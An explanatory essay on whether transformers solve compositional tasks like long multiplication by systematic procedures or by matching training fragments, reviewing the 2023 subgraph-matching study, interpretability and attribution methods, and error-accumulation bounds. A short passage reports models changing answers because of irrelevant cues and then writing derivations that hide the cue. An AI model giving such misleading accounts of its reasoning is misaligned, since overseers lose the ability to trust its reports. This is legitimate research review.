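# Limits of transformers on compositional tasks, and what they imply for reading reasoning off model internals

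## Compositional tasks, transformers and the meaning of attribution

A compositional task is one whose answer comes from combining the results of smaller steps. In long multiplication, for example, a pupil multiplies digit by digit, carries and adds. Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions of this kind correctly, often without writing out the intermediate steps.

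A correct answer does not establish how the model reached it. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have first identified Texas and then its capital. Or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text, without representing Texas at all. Researchers call the unstated middle item, here Texas, the bridge entity. A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips steps the task seems to require. Researchers have disagreed about how often models take shortcuts since *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, largely answer compositional problems by matching fragments of solutions from their training data.

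A model computes its answer through arithmetic, and a researcher who has its weights can record every number in that computation, or change one and run the model again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn those numbers into a procedure a person can follow. The hard part is telling whether a structure they find is the model's reasoning or a product of their tools.

### The computation graph of 7 × 49

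To check whether a model followed the steps of a procedure, we need those steps written down. Dziri and colleagues write them as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and arrows show which values it comes from. Their example, 7 × 49 by long multiplication, has fourteen nodes. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the input.

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
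|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits of the problem |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 8, 2 | units and tens of 63, then units and tens of 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 + 6 (the carry from 63) |
| 4 | 4, 1 | units and tens of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 1 (the carry from 14) |
| 6 | 343 | the digits 3, 4 and 3, joined |

Everything between the input digits and 343 is an intermediate value. The depth of the graph is its highest layer number, 6 here, and it measures how many operations must be done in sequence. The two multiplications in layer 1 do not depend on each other, so together they add only one to the depth.

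A subgraph is any piece of the graph. The subgraphs that matter most in this debate consist of one node and everything that leads to it. For the node 14, that includes 7, 4, 9, 63, 28, 6 and 8. The same subgraph appears in 7 × 149 and 7 × 2,349. A system that had stored it from one of these problems could reuse it in the others without being able to multiply in general, which is called subgraph matching.

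Depth, however, depends on the procedure used to solve the problem. Many people multiplying 49 by 7 add the carried 6 to 28 immediately, get 34 and write a 3 after it, which makes nine nodes and a depth of 4. Someone quick at mental arithmetic subtracts 7 from 350. Someone who remembers that 49 is seven squared and 343 is seven cubed does no multiplication. So a researcher who searches a network for 63 and 28 and finds neither has shown only that the network did not do long multiplication in this form, not that it didn't work out the answer.

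### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation.

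Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of the Dallas question can pick up something from the vector at "Dallas". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, computes at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Both add their output to it, and *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) accordingly puts the work of layer *l* in one line:

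xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here x is the vector at a position, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. The running sum is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer as a set of parallel residual streams, one for each token, which the layers read from and write to.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore do any computation that precedes the first token of its answer within a fixed number of layers. If it writes "7 × 9 = 63" first, it can use that text as input, and each token it writes adds another forward pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026),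 a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls reasoning without written steps implicit and reasoning with written steps explicit.

A model's written steps are often not enough to establish how it reached its answer. The survey collects cases in which a model changed its answer because of an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the multiple-choice options, and then wrote a plausible derivation that does not mention the cue. Written reasoning is evidence about a model's computation, but it is no substitute for examining the internals.

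### Systematic solutions and unfamiliar inputs

Must a system that can compute 7 × 49 also be able to compute 9 × 47? Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the same kind of question about minds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They used it to argue against connectionism, the attempt to explain thought by networks of simple connected units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone using a phrase book, by contrast, can learn any line without learning the rest. Speakers can understand both sentences, they argued, because sentences have parts, and speakers know the parts and the rule for combining them. Thoughts are related in the same way, so they concluded that mental representations must have parts too. The connectionist networks of the time had nothing that corresponded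 to parts, since an arrow between two units meant only that the state of one affected the state of the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, but argued that a network that did not do so left the systematic character of thought unexplained.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the long debate that followed. David Chalmers replied that the original argument proves too much, since it would deny systematicity to every network, including those that implement a symbolic machine and, presumably, the brain. Kenneth Aizawa and others argued that structured symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

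Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, apply Aizawa's point to current models. They argue that transformers permit systematic behaviour without requiring it, so the failures of these models to recombine familiar pieces are architectural, and written reasoning is one of several patches. This conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. If the architecture permits systematic behaviour without requiring it, researchers would have to examine a particular trained network to find out whether it has learned a systematic solution.

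A network's solution is systematic if it applies the same rule to any valid input, including combinations and sizes absent from the training data. Test cases of the same kind as the training cases are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution cases differ from the training cases, but the label means little without a description of how they differ. In the 1990s, Robert Hadley proposed grades of difficulty for generalization. For example, handling a new sequence of familiar words is easier than handling "Mary loves John" when Mary was never the subject of any training sentence.

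A 2018 experiment by Loula, Baroni and Lake, also described in the encyclopedia, shows how much depends on the choice of test. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to interpret commands in a tiny artificial language. The networks correctly interpreted commands containing "jump around right", a phrase absent from their training, but did very badly on commands longer than the training examples. Someone who had run only the first test would have concluded that the networks' solution was systematic.

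### Four ways of reading the internals

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the carry in a multiplication, from a model's activations. *Undercurrent* (2026) repeats a known warning that the probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the result from the model.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own final conversion step to the residual stream at a middle layer. This gives the token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. If the lens gives "Texas" at a middle layer on the Dallas question, the bridge entity is probably in the stream at that layer.

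Both techniques only observe the model. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* is an example of what observation can yield. It compares a model trained on multiplication in the standard way with one trained on written steps that were gradually removed. Once the steps were gone, the researchers could decode intermediate values, such as running sums, from the second model's internal states but not from the standard model's. This result alone shows that the sums are present, but not that later computation uses them.

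To find out whether the model uses a value, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In the common form, activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt, as *MicroLens* (2026) explains. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 7 × 42, where the first carry is 1, and copies the activation that seems to hold the carry into a run on 7 × 49, where the carry is 6. If the model is doing long multiplication and the activation does hold the carry, the answer should change from 343 to 293. A stored answer to either problem would not produce 293, since 7 × 42 is 294 and 7 × 49 is 343.

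Attribution scores each candidate by how much it contributed to one output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods by whether the candidates are input features, model components or training examples. They find that all three kinds use much the same techniques. A researcher may remove a candidate and measure how the output changes, compute how sensitive the output is to a small change in the candidate, or fit a simple linear model to the behaviour.

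For components, the easiest version exploits the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Let W be the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. If one holds fixed a rescaling step that comes just before it, the scores equal

x⁰W + Σ (aˡ + mˡ)W

and the term for layer *l* is that layer's direct contribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this the name direct logit attribution. It counts only what a layer writes straight towards the output. A layer that works out "Texas" and leaves it for a later layer to use could score close to zero for "Austin", although the answer depends on it. Attribution graphs try to recover such chains. They show which internal features contributed to an output and through which other features, as calculated in a more readable stand-in for the model.

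An arrow in an attribution graph therefore means roughly that one node affects another, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed an arrow in a network diagram to mean. The arrows in the graph of 7 × 49 also represent an operation, since 14 is the *sum* of 8 and 6. The two kinds of graph can look alike, but interpreting an attribution graph as showing such operations requires further evidence.

Attribution can also mean identifying which training examples shaped an output. The direct method is to retrain the model without one example and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large training set is impractical, so researchers rely on approximations such as influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the word "attribution" overloaded. Confusing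 its meanings does harm here because the subgraph matching hypothesis is both that certain fragments were in the training data and that the model answers by reusing them. A researcher could trace 343 to a handful of internal features without learning whether they encode a rule or a stored fragment, or find 7 × 149 in a training document without learning what the model does with it.

### Three questions that often run together

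Arguments about whether a model "really reasons" tend to shift between three questions. What did the model compute on this input? Would the same computation work on new inputs? Does the researcher's method for examining the model's internals correctly identify that computation?

Whether a network computes the intermediate steps of one problem and whether its method works on others are surprisingly independent. A network could reproduce every node of the 7 × 49 graph but have too few layers for long chains of carries. It would then fail on larger numbers, but that failure wouldn't show that it had matched fragments on 7 × 49. Another network could round 49 up to 50 and subtract 7, and use the same method for any number ending in 9. This would work on many cases outside its training data, yet a search of its internals would find neither 63 nor 28. A third network might simply have memorised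 343, and a strong enough probe could still "find" 63 in it by multiplying the 7 and the 9 itself.

The natural way to test whether a solution extends is to measure accuracy on well-chosen unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy is weaker evidence about the steps a model took, because models often reach right answers by shortcuts, as Pan and colleagues stress, and a good shortcut can still work on fairly unfamiliar inputs. Interventions on a model's internals give the strongest evidence about what it computed on a particular input. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the activations of the models they studied, so they had to argue from answers and written steps.

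The method is hardest to validate on a large language model, because nobody knows the model's true computation and so can't compare the explanation with it. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it reproduces the model's own steps as well as its outputs. Matching outputs are easy to verify. The cleanest way to check the steps is to test the method on a network whose computation the researchers know because they built it in.

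## The 2023 study that proposed subgraph matching

In early 2023, chatbots that wrote fluent solutions to hard-looking problems still got ordinary multiplication wrong. Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures were incidental or came from how transformers handle any problem with many steps. Between January and May of that year, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks whose full procedures they could write as computation graphs. They concluded that the models were largely matching subgraphs, and gave a separate mathematical argument that small errors accumulate over long chains of steps. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still argue over the conclusion, and some of the evidence for it is much stronger than the rest.

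### Three tasks with a known procedure

The multiplication problems used numbers of up to five digits. The logic grid puzzles, often called Einstein's puzzles, describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in attributes such as name, favourite sport and car. The solver fills in a table of these attributes using clues such as "Arnold is in the third house", which together allow only one solution. In a puzzle's graph, each node is a partly filled table, and each step fills the cell that needs the fewest clues.

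In the remaining task, a model receives a list of integers between −5 and 5 and has to choose the ones with the largest sum, never taking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is 3 and 5, for a total of 8. The standard method is dynamic programming, which means solving smaller versions of the problem and reusing the results. Write aᵢ for the number in position i and bᵢ for the best total available from position i to the end of the list. Then

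bᵢ = max(bᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + bᵢ₊₂, 0)

because one can skip the number, take it and skip its neighbour, or take nothing at all. Working backwards through the example gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second sweep from the front then recovers which numbers made up the 8.

Besides depth, the researchers measured a graph's average parallelism, which is its number of nodes divided by its depth. For 7 × 49, that is 14/6, or about 2.3. A high value means many intermediate results for each step in the sequence. Accuracy fell as parallelism rose and as the problems grew.

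### Accuracy on familiar and on larger problems

With no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Dziri and colleagues reported in a later summary that GPT-4's accuracy was 4% on four-digit by four-digit problems. When they added a few solutions to the prompt with every step written out, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92% on the three-digit by three-digit problems but stayed near zero on the hardest ones.

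To test whether the models had failed for lack of training, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples of each task. They used about 1.8 million multiplications (up to three digits by three, or four by two), about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and about 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. For multiplication and the lists, this was nearly every possible problem of those sizes, apart from a tenth held back for validation and another tenth for testing. GPT-3 became almost perfect on the held-back problems, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones, such as lists of six to ten numbers. The same thing happened when the researchers divided the problems by the depth or width of their graphs instead of by size.

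They then trained GPT-3 on solutions that included the written steps, this time using only multiplications up to three digits by two. The model scored between 92% and 100% on problems of those sizes but again failed on larger ones, even though it had seen the procedure written out many thousands of times.

One possible cause was tokenization, since GPT-3 may read several digits as a single token. To test this, the researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits, using one token per digit. It still failed on test problems with two three-digit numbers. These were well within its training range, so the failure reflects how hard multiplication is to learn from answers alone and has little to do with extending a method to larger numbers.

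The researchers might also have stopped training too early. Some small networks start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. The researchers therefore kept training GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 training steps without written solutions, which cost $50,000, and for 30,000 with them, which cost another $40,000. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve. They acknowledged that even longer training might have worked. Their budget clearly limited what they could try, since they estimated that training on every multiplication up to five digits by five would cost $12 million, even without written solutions.

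GPT-3's solution was therefore not systematic, if a systematic solution must handle problems of any valid size. It is much less clear that fragment matching was the reason. Alexis Gallagher (2024), in an admiring commentary for the research lab Answer.AI, points to later work by McLeish and colleagues, who changed how a transformer represents the position of each digit and found that it could then add numbers much longer than any in its training data. If transformers had failed at long additions because they lost track of place value, the same problem could explain some of the collapse in multiplication. However, multiplication did not improve as much with the change, and Gallagher leaves open why.

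### Guessing digits without the full computation

A wrong product is often partly right, with correct digits at the two ends and errors between them. To explain this, Dziri and colleagues worked out how much of the uncertainty about an output digit disappears once one knows a few of the input digits. They call the measure relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

Here Y is an output digit and X is a set of input digits. H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the average uncertainty about it, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when one knows X. The result is 0 if the input digits are no help and 1 if they settle the matter. For two five-digit numbers, the values include these:

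| Digit of the product | Digits one knows | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | last digit of one number | 0.223 |
| Last | last digits of both | 1.000 |
| Second to last | last digits of both | 0.101 |
| First | first digit of one number | 0.199 |
| First | first digits of both | 0.793 |
| Second | first digits of both | 0.088 |

The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product because all the other digit products are multiples of ten. In 47 × 56, 7 times 6 is 42, so the product ends in 2. Knowing just one of the last digits can narrow the options, since any multiple of a number ending in 5 ends in 0 or 5. The first digits can also be informative. If two-digit numbers begin with 4 and 5, their product lies between 40 × 50 = 2,000 and 49 × 59 = 2,891, so it begins with 2. The middle digits depend on many products and carries.

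The list task has shortcuts too. In a list of ten numbers, the first three predict whether the first number belongs in the best selection, with a relative information gain of 0.97. Someone could get most of the answer right by looking only at each number and its neighbours.

The models' partial successes fitted these predictions, both with and without written steps. In multiplication, they also tended to get the answer's length and number of trailing zeros right even when the full answer was wrong.

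Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found a similar pattern after fine-tuning two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiplications of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the answer and fell to about 10% in the middle. For each position, they also calculated how often a few input digits, with the rest set to zero, would give the correct digit, and the results followed the same U shape. They conclude that the models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts rather than the algorithm. The match is suggestive, but a network running an unreliable version of long multiplication would probably also do worst in the middle, because the middle columns add up the most products.

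Models can also fail to use a shortcut that always works. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) ran Llama 2 and Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same problems, switching off random parts of the network, and counted how often each digit came out. On 592 × 392, which is 232,064, both sizes of Llama 2 gave the first digit with high confidence. They gave the last digit in only about 20% of runs, although finding it requires only 2 × 2. Across ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 had an average confidence of 0.86 in the correct first digit and 0.13 in the correct last digit. When the researchers supplied the rest of the answer, confidence in the last digit rose to 0.43, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the others.

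Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models get the first digit by rounding, for example to 600 × 400. This usually works but can fail near a boundary, since 316 × 316 is 99,856 while 317 × 317 is 100,489. The information gain for the last digit is 1, the maximum, and higher than for the first digit, yet these models did far worse on the last digit. Information gain can identify a shortcut in the data, but finding out whether a model uses it requires testing the model.

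### Searching the training data for fragments

Models get some answers partly right because some digits can be guessed. To explain the fully correct answers, Dziri and colleagues looked for larger pieces of each solution in the training data.

1. The fine-tuned GPT-3 solves a test problem in writing, and the researchers turn what it wrote into a computation graph, mistakes included.
2. For each node they take its full computation, which is the node together with everything that leads to it.
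3. A full computation counts as seen if some training graph contains the same one, with the same values joined in the same way.
4. They average how often the full computations occur in the training data, separately for each depth and for problems with right and wrong final answers.

In 7 × 49, the full computation of 63 consists of 7, 9 and their product, and it appears in a great many training problems. The full computation of 34 needs 7, 4 and 9 in the right places, so it appears less often. The full computations of the deepest values include almost the whole problem. Because the researchers kept the test problems out of the training data, the frequency of these computations in that data is close to zero, whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

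At smaller depths, in both multiplication and the list task, full computations from problems the model answered correctly had appeared in training significantly more often than those from problems it got wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than a general ability to reason.

Some of that difference comes from the method of counting. Suppose GPT-3 writes 7 × 9 = 65. A program generated the training solutions, so none of them contains that step, and the node counts as unseen along with everything computed from it. Wrong answers usually contain wrong steps, so they would score lower even if GPT-3 had learned the general method and only made occasional mistakes. Counting the fragments of the *correct* solution to each problem, whatever the model wrote, would avoid this.

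It is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Since the training data included most problems of each size, 7 × 9 = 63 should occur in it about as often as 6 × 8 = 48, as should any two correct fragments of the same shape. The remaining differences in frequency would come from problem size, because the fragments of a short problem recur inside many longer ones. But short problems are also easier by any method, systematic or not. Comparing fragments of equal depth removes some of this effect, but problems can still differ in number of digits.

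Even a gap that survived both corrections would be only a correlation. A network that learns a rule from examples may also apply it more reliably to the kinds of cases it saw more often in training. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that they had no access to the models' activations, so they could not see whether GPT-3 was retrieving a fragment or calculating.

The hypothesis is also somewhat vague. The test counts only exact copies of a fragment, but the researchers also write of "analogical" matching, and Gallagher asks what kind of approximate matching they mean. Without an answer, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. Later researchers defined pattern matching formally and tested it on artificial tasks whose training data they controlled.

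### Errors in the written steps

The written solutions also allowed the researchers to see where things went wrong. They sorted the nodes of each graph into four categories, which a faulty solution of 7 × 49 can illustrate:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The node and everything before it have right values and come from right steps | 7 × 9 = 63 |
| Local error | The inputs are right, but the step is wrong | 8 + 6 = 15 |
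| Propagation error | The step is right, but an input is wrong | The units digit of 15 is 5 |
| Restoration error | The value is right, but the step is wrong | The units digit of 15 is 4 |

The restoration error is strange because an incorrect step produces the correct value. The units digit of 15 is not 4, but a correct solution would have 4 at that point, so a model that writes 4 can still arrive at 343.

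Almost all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues inferred that the models could perform single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not plan and combine them. But a careful person who occasionally slips would produce a similar pattern. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and an early mistake carries into every later value that depends on it.

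Restoration errors, which were common in the puzzles and the list task, are harder to explain as slips. If a model writes down the wrong running totals but still selects the right numbers, it did not get the selection from those totals. In the list task, it could have got the selection from the input, since a few neighbouring numbers nearly determine each choice.

Restoration errors were rare in multiplication, but 82.3% of the correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit problems followed written steps that contained at least one error. The model that wrote out its steps had been trained only on problems up to three digits by two. The researchers suggest that many of these products appeared in GPT-3's original training data, which would have contained the problem and its answer far more often than the steps in between.

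That explanation is possible, but there are 810,000 four-by-two multiplications, and it seems unlikely that many of them appear in ordinary text. GPT-3 might also have computed the answer internally in some other way, or miswritten a step while continuing with the right value. The figure is also a percentage of correct answers only, and GPT-3 mostly failed at sizes it had not trained on, so the figure may describe few problems. It is still the study's best evidence that a model's written steps can differ from the process that produces its answer, though it does not identify that process.

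### Tracing answers to pretraining documents

The fragment count covered only the researchers' fine-tuning examples, but language models learn most of what they know earlier, in pretraining on a huge collection of text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the reasoning questions were simple enough for them to get at least 80% right.

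The ranking used influence functions, which score a document x as follows:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its training loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The two gradients indicate how a small change in the weights would affect the answer and the document. If the changes that help the model predict the document also make the answer more probable, the score is positive. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data holds each weight in place. Nobody can compute H exactly for billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and covers only the MLPs.

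The researchers found that a document that made one slope calculation more probable tended to do the same for slope calculations with different numbers, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. Among the 500 most influential documents for each question, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They still found only two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger.

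A search of part of the data found the missing steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in lower-ranked documents. The documents near the top often showed how to do a calculation, such as a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. Documents of this kind were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

This is good evidence against the crudest form of matching, in which a model looks up an answer or combines two stored results from particular documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from procedural knowledge, but add that models may still retrieve answers in other cases. However, their method could hardly detect a very common fragment, because an influence score estimates the effect of one document. So many web pages contain 7 − 4 = 3 that removing any one of them would hardly matter, and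 none would rank high even if the model had memorised the subtraction from all of them together. A formula for slopes is rarer, so a single page containing it can have more effect.

The researchers also acknowledge that they ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, which might have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. They think this unlikely, partly because the top documents were so plainly relevant. They also repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and the correlations mostly vanished. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, although one might expect reasoning to draw on a wider range of sources.

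Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning data instead. Hard mathematics problems contributed most to correct answers in mathematics. They also helped with programming, though easy programming tasks helped more. The researchers therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model then rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark. The AIME24 gain is weak evidence because it amounts to about three problems. The influence of mathematics on programming is more interesting because the two kinds of problem share few literal fragments. It might reflect a common way of reasoning, or only a common style of setting out an argument.

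Influence scores alone cannot distinguish between those two explanations. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on small models. They removed all the sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and confirmed that a model trained without those sentences no longer learned the property. They then checked whether influence functions would pick out the same sentences in the full data. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property, but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", and at most 35% for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, with the same family of approximation as Ruis and colleagues, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris without France.

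Most of these sentences were still relevant in some way. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the one on procedural knowledge, did not isolate the property being studied. A page with a slope formula might be influential because of the procedure or because of its notation and layout. Ruis and colleagues' control questions make it unlikely that layout explains the whole effect, though they did trace some of the correlation to how the steps were formatted.

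A more direct test is to delete the procedures and train again. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathaMAGICal* with a small transformer trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples in a fixed layout, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in ordinary English, and computer code. They started from a version of the model that could solve only a few of 200 test problems and continued training it with a different form removed in each run. With a random portion of the data removed instead, the model solved 148 problems. It solved about 144 without the English procedures, 139 without the code, 126 without the isolated facts, and none without the worked examples.

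This may contradict the idea that procedures in any form teach a model to reason less than it first appears to. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so removing them may have deprived the model of the answer format as much as the method. The English and the code may also have been dispensable only because the worked examples were still there. Lee and colleagues also checked attribution scores against retraining, using a different method from Ruis and colleagues. Scores for 100 steps of training predicted the effect of removing data very well, but scores for a whole run were barely better than chance. Rankings of individual pieces of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed.

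The same experiment also tested composition. The model trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, but never on ones that required adding and then multiplying. When trained on the full data, it solved all 200 test problems in the new order, but its accuracy held only for numbers within the training range.

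## Theory of multi-step computation, and what written reasoning changed

Someone who knows long multiplication can still get a product wrong through a single slip. Dziri and colleagues supplemented their experiments with two mathematical results about how such slips add up. Both results apply to any solver with some chance of error at each step, so they don't depend on subgraph matching or even on transformers. They concluded that, without a separate planner or a way of refining the answers, transformers would be most useful for problems that have few steps or need only an approximate answer.

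### How errors add up

The simpler result concerns steps that don't depend on each other. To multiply by an n-digit number, one can multiply by each digit separately and then shift and add the n partial products. Suppose a model gets each partial product wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent, and the final addition is always right. The probability that every partial product is right is then

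(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, this is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500.

Wrong partial products can still give the right total if their errors cancel. If this happens with probability at most cₙ when there are errors, accuracy is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]. In long multiplication, cₙ shrinks tenfold with each extra digit, so accuracy still tends to zero.

The other result covers steps that build on each other, like the running totals in the list task. Let sₙ be the probability that the value after n steps is right. There are two ways for that to happen. Either the previous value was right and the model made no new error, or the previous value was wrong and the model landed on the right one anyway, which has a probability of at most c. So

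sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

To see where this bound settles, set sₙ and sₙ₋₁ to the same value s. Then s(ε + c) = c, which gives

s = c / (c + ε)

Each step multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − ε − c. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the upper bound on accuracy falls towards 9%. If recovery is impossible, c is 0 and the bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ again.

In their informal statement of both results, Dziri and colleagues write that the probability of error "decreases" exponentially as n grows. This is a slip in wording, since the minimum probability of error in their formulas rises with n and the probability of a right answer falls.

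### Fixed and independent errors

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't set a length at which models must fail, because ε can change. If training cuts ε from 1% to 0.01%, accuracy over 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 95%.

Errors are not independent either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that a formula of the form (1 − r)ⁿ fits real models badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all write out their reasoning before answering, on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included the list problem from the 2023 study and multiplication of 7,869 by ever longer numbers. Their own formula assumes that attention picks up a little noise from every token it should ignore, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated noise crosses a threshold. It has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate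 r and the number q of directions in which a wrong token can compete with the right one. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length L is

1 − exp(−1/(rL²))

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 4% at length 500. A constant error rate of 1% would give 61%, 37% and 0.7% at the same lengths. The noise formula therefore predicts a plateau of near-perfect answers followed by a steep fall, and accuracy followed a curve of this shape in most of the tests.

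A good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause. A version of the formula that treats the noise from different tokens as uncorrelated fits about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the prompt specified a digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise switches methods depending on the length of the numbers. Their most persuasive evidence comes from changing the prompt. When they told Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place (7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9), it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

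Errors can also cluster on particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps n red and n blue pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. It gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never erred on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. The hard moves differed from model to model, which suggests the difficulty lies in the models rather than the puzzle.

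### What checking and backtracking do to the bound

The second result requires c to be small. Dziri and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that a step applied to a wrong value rarely produces the right one by chance. That holds for a solver that never rechecks its work, but a model that writes out its steps can reread them, notice a contradiction and start again from an earlier line, so c also includes the chance of finding and repairing a mistake.

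The effect is large even when the checks are imperfect. Each row of this table assumes a 1% chance of error per step:

| Procedure | Accuracy after 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 37% | 0.7% |
| A check catches 90% of wrong steps, and the model redoes them | 90% | 60% |
| Three independent attempts at each step, with a majority vote | 97% | 86% |
| A 20% chance at every step of repairing an earlier error | 95% | 95% |

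Accuracy still decays with checks and votes, because an error that gets through is permanent. If errors can be repaired later, accuracy levels off, because c/(c + ε) is now 0.20/0.21, or about 0.95. The inequality still holds, but it no longer implies that a long computation must fail. Repair requires extra writing.

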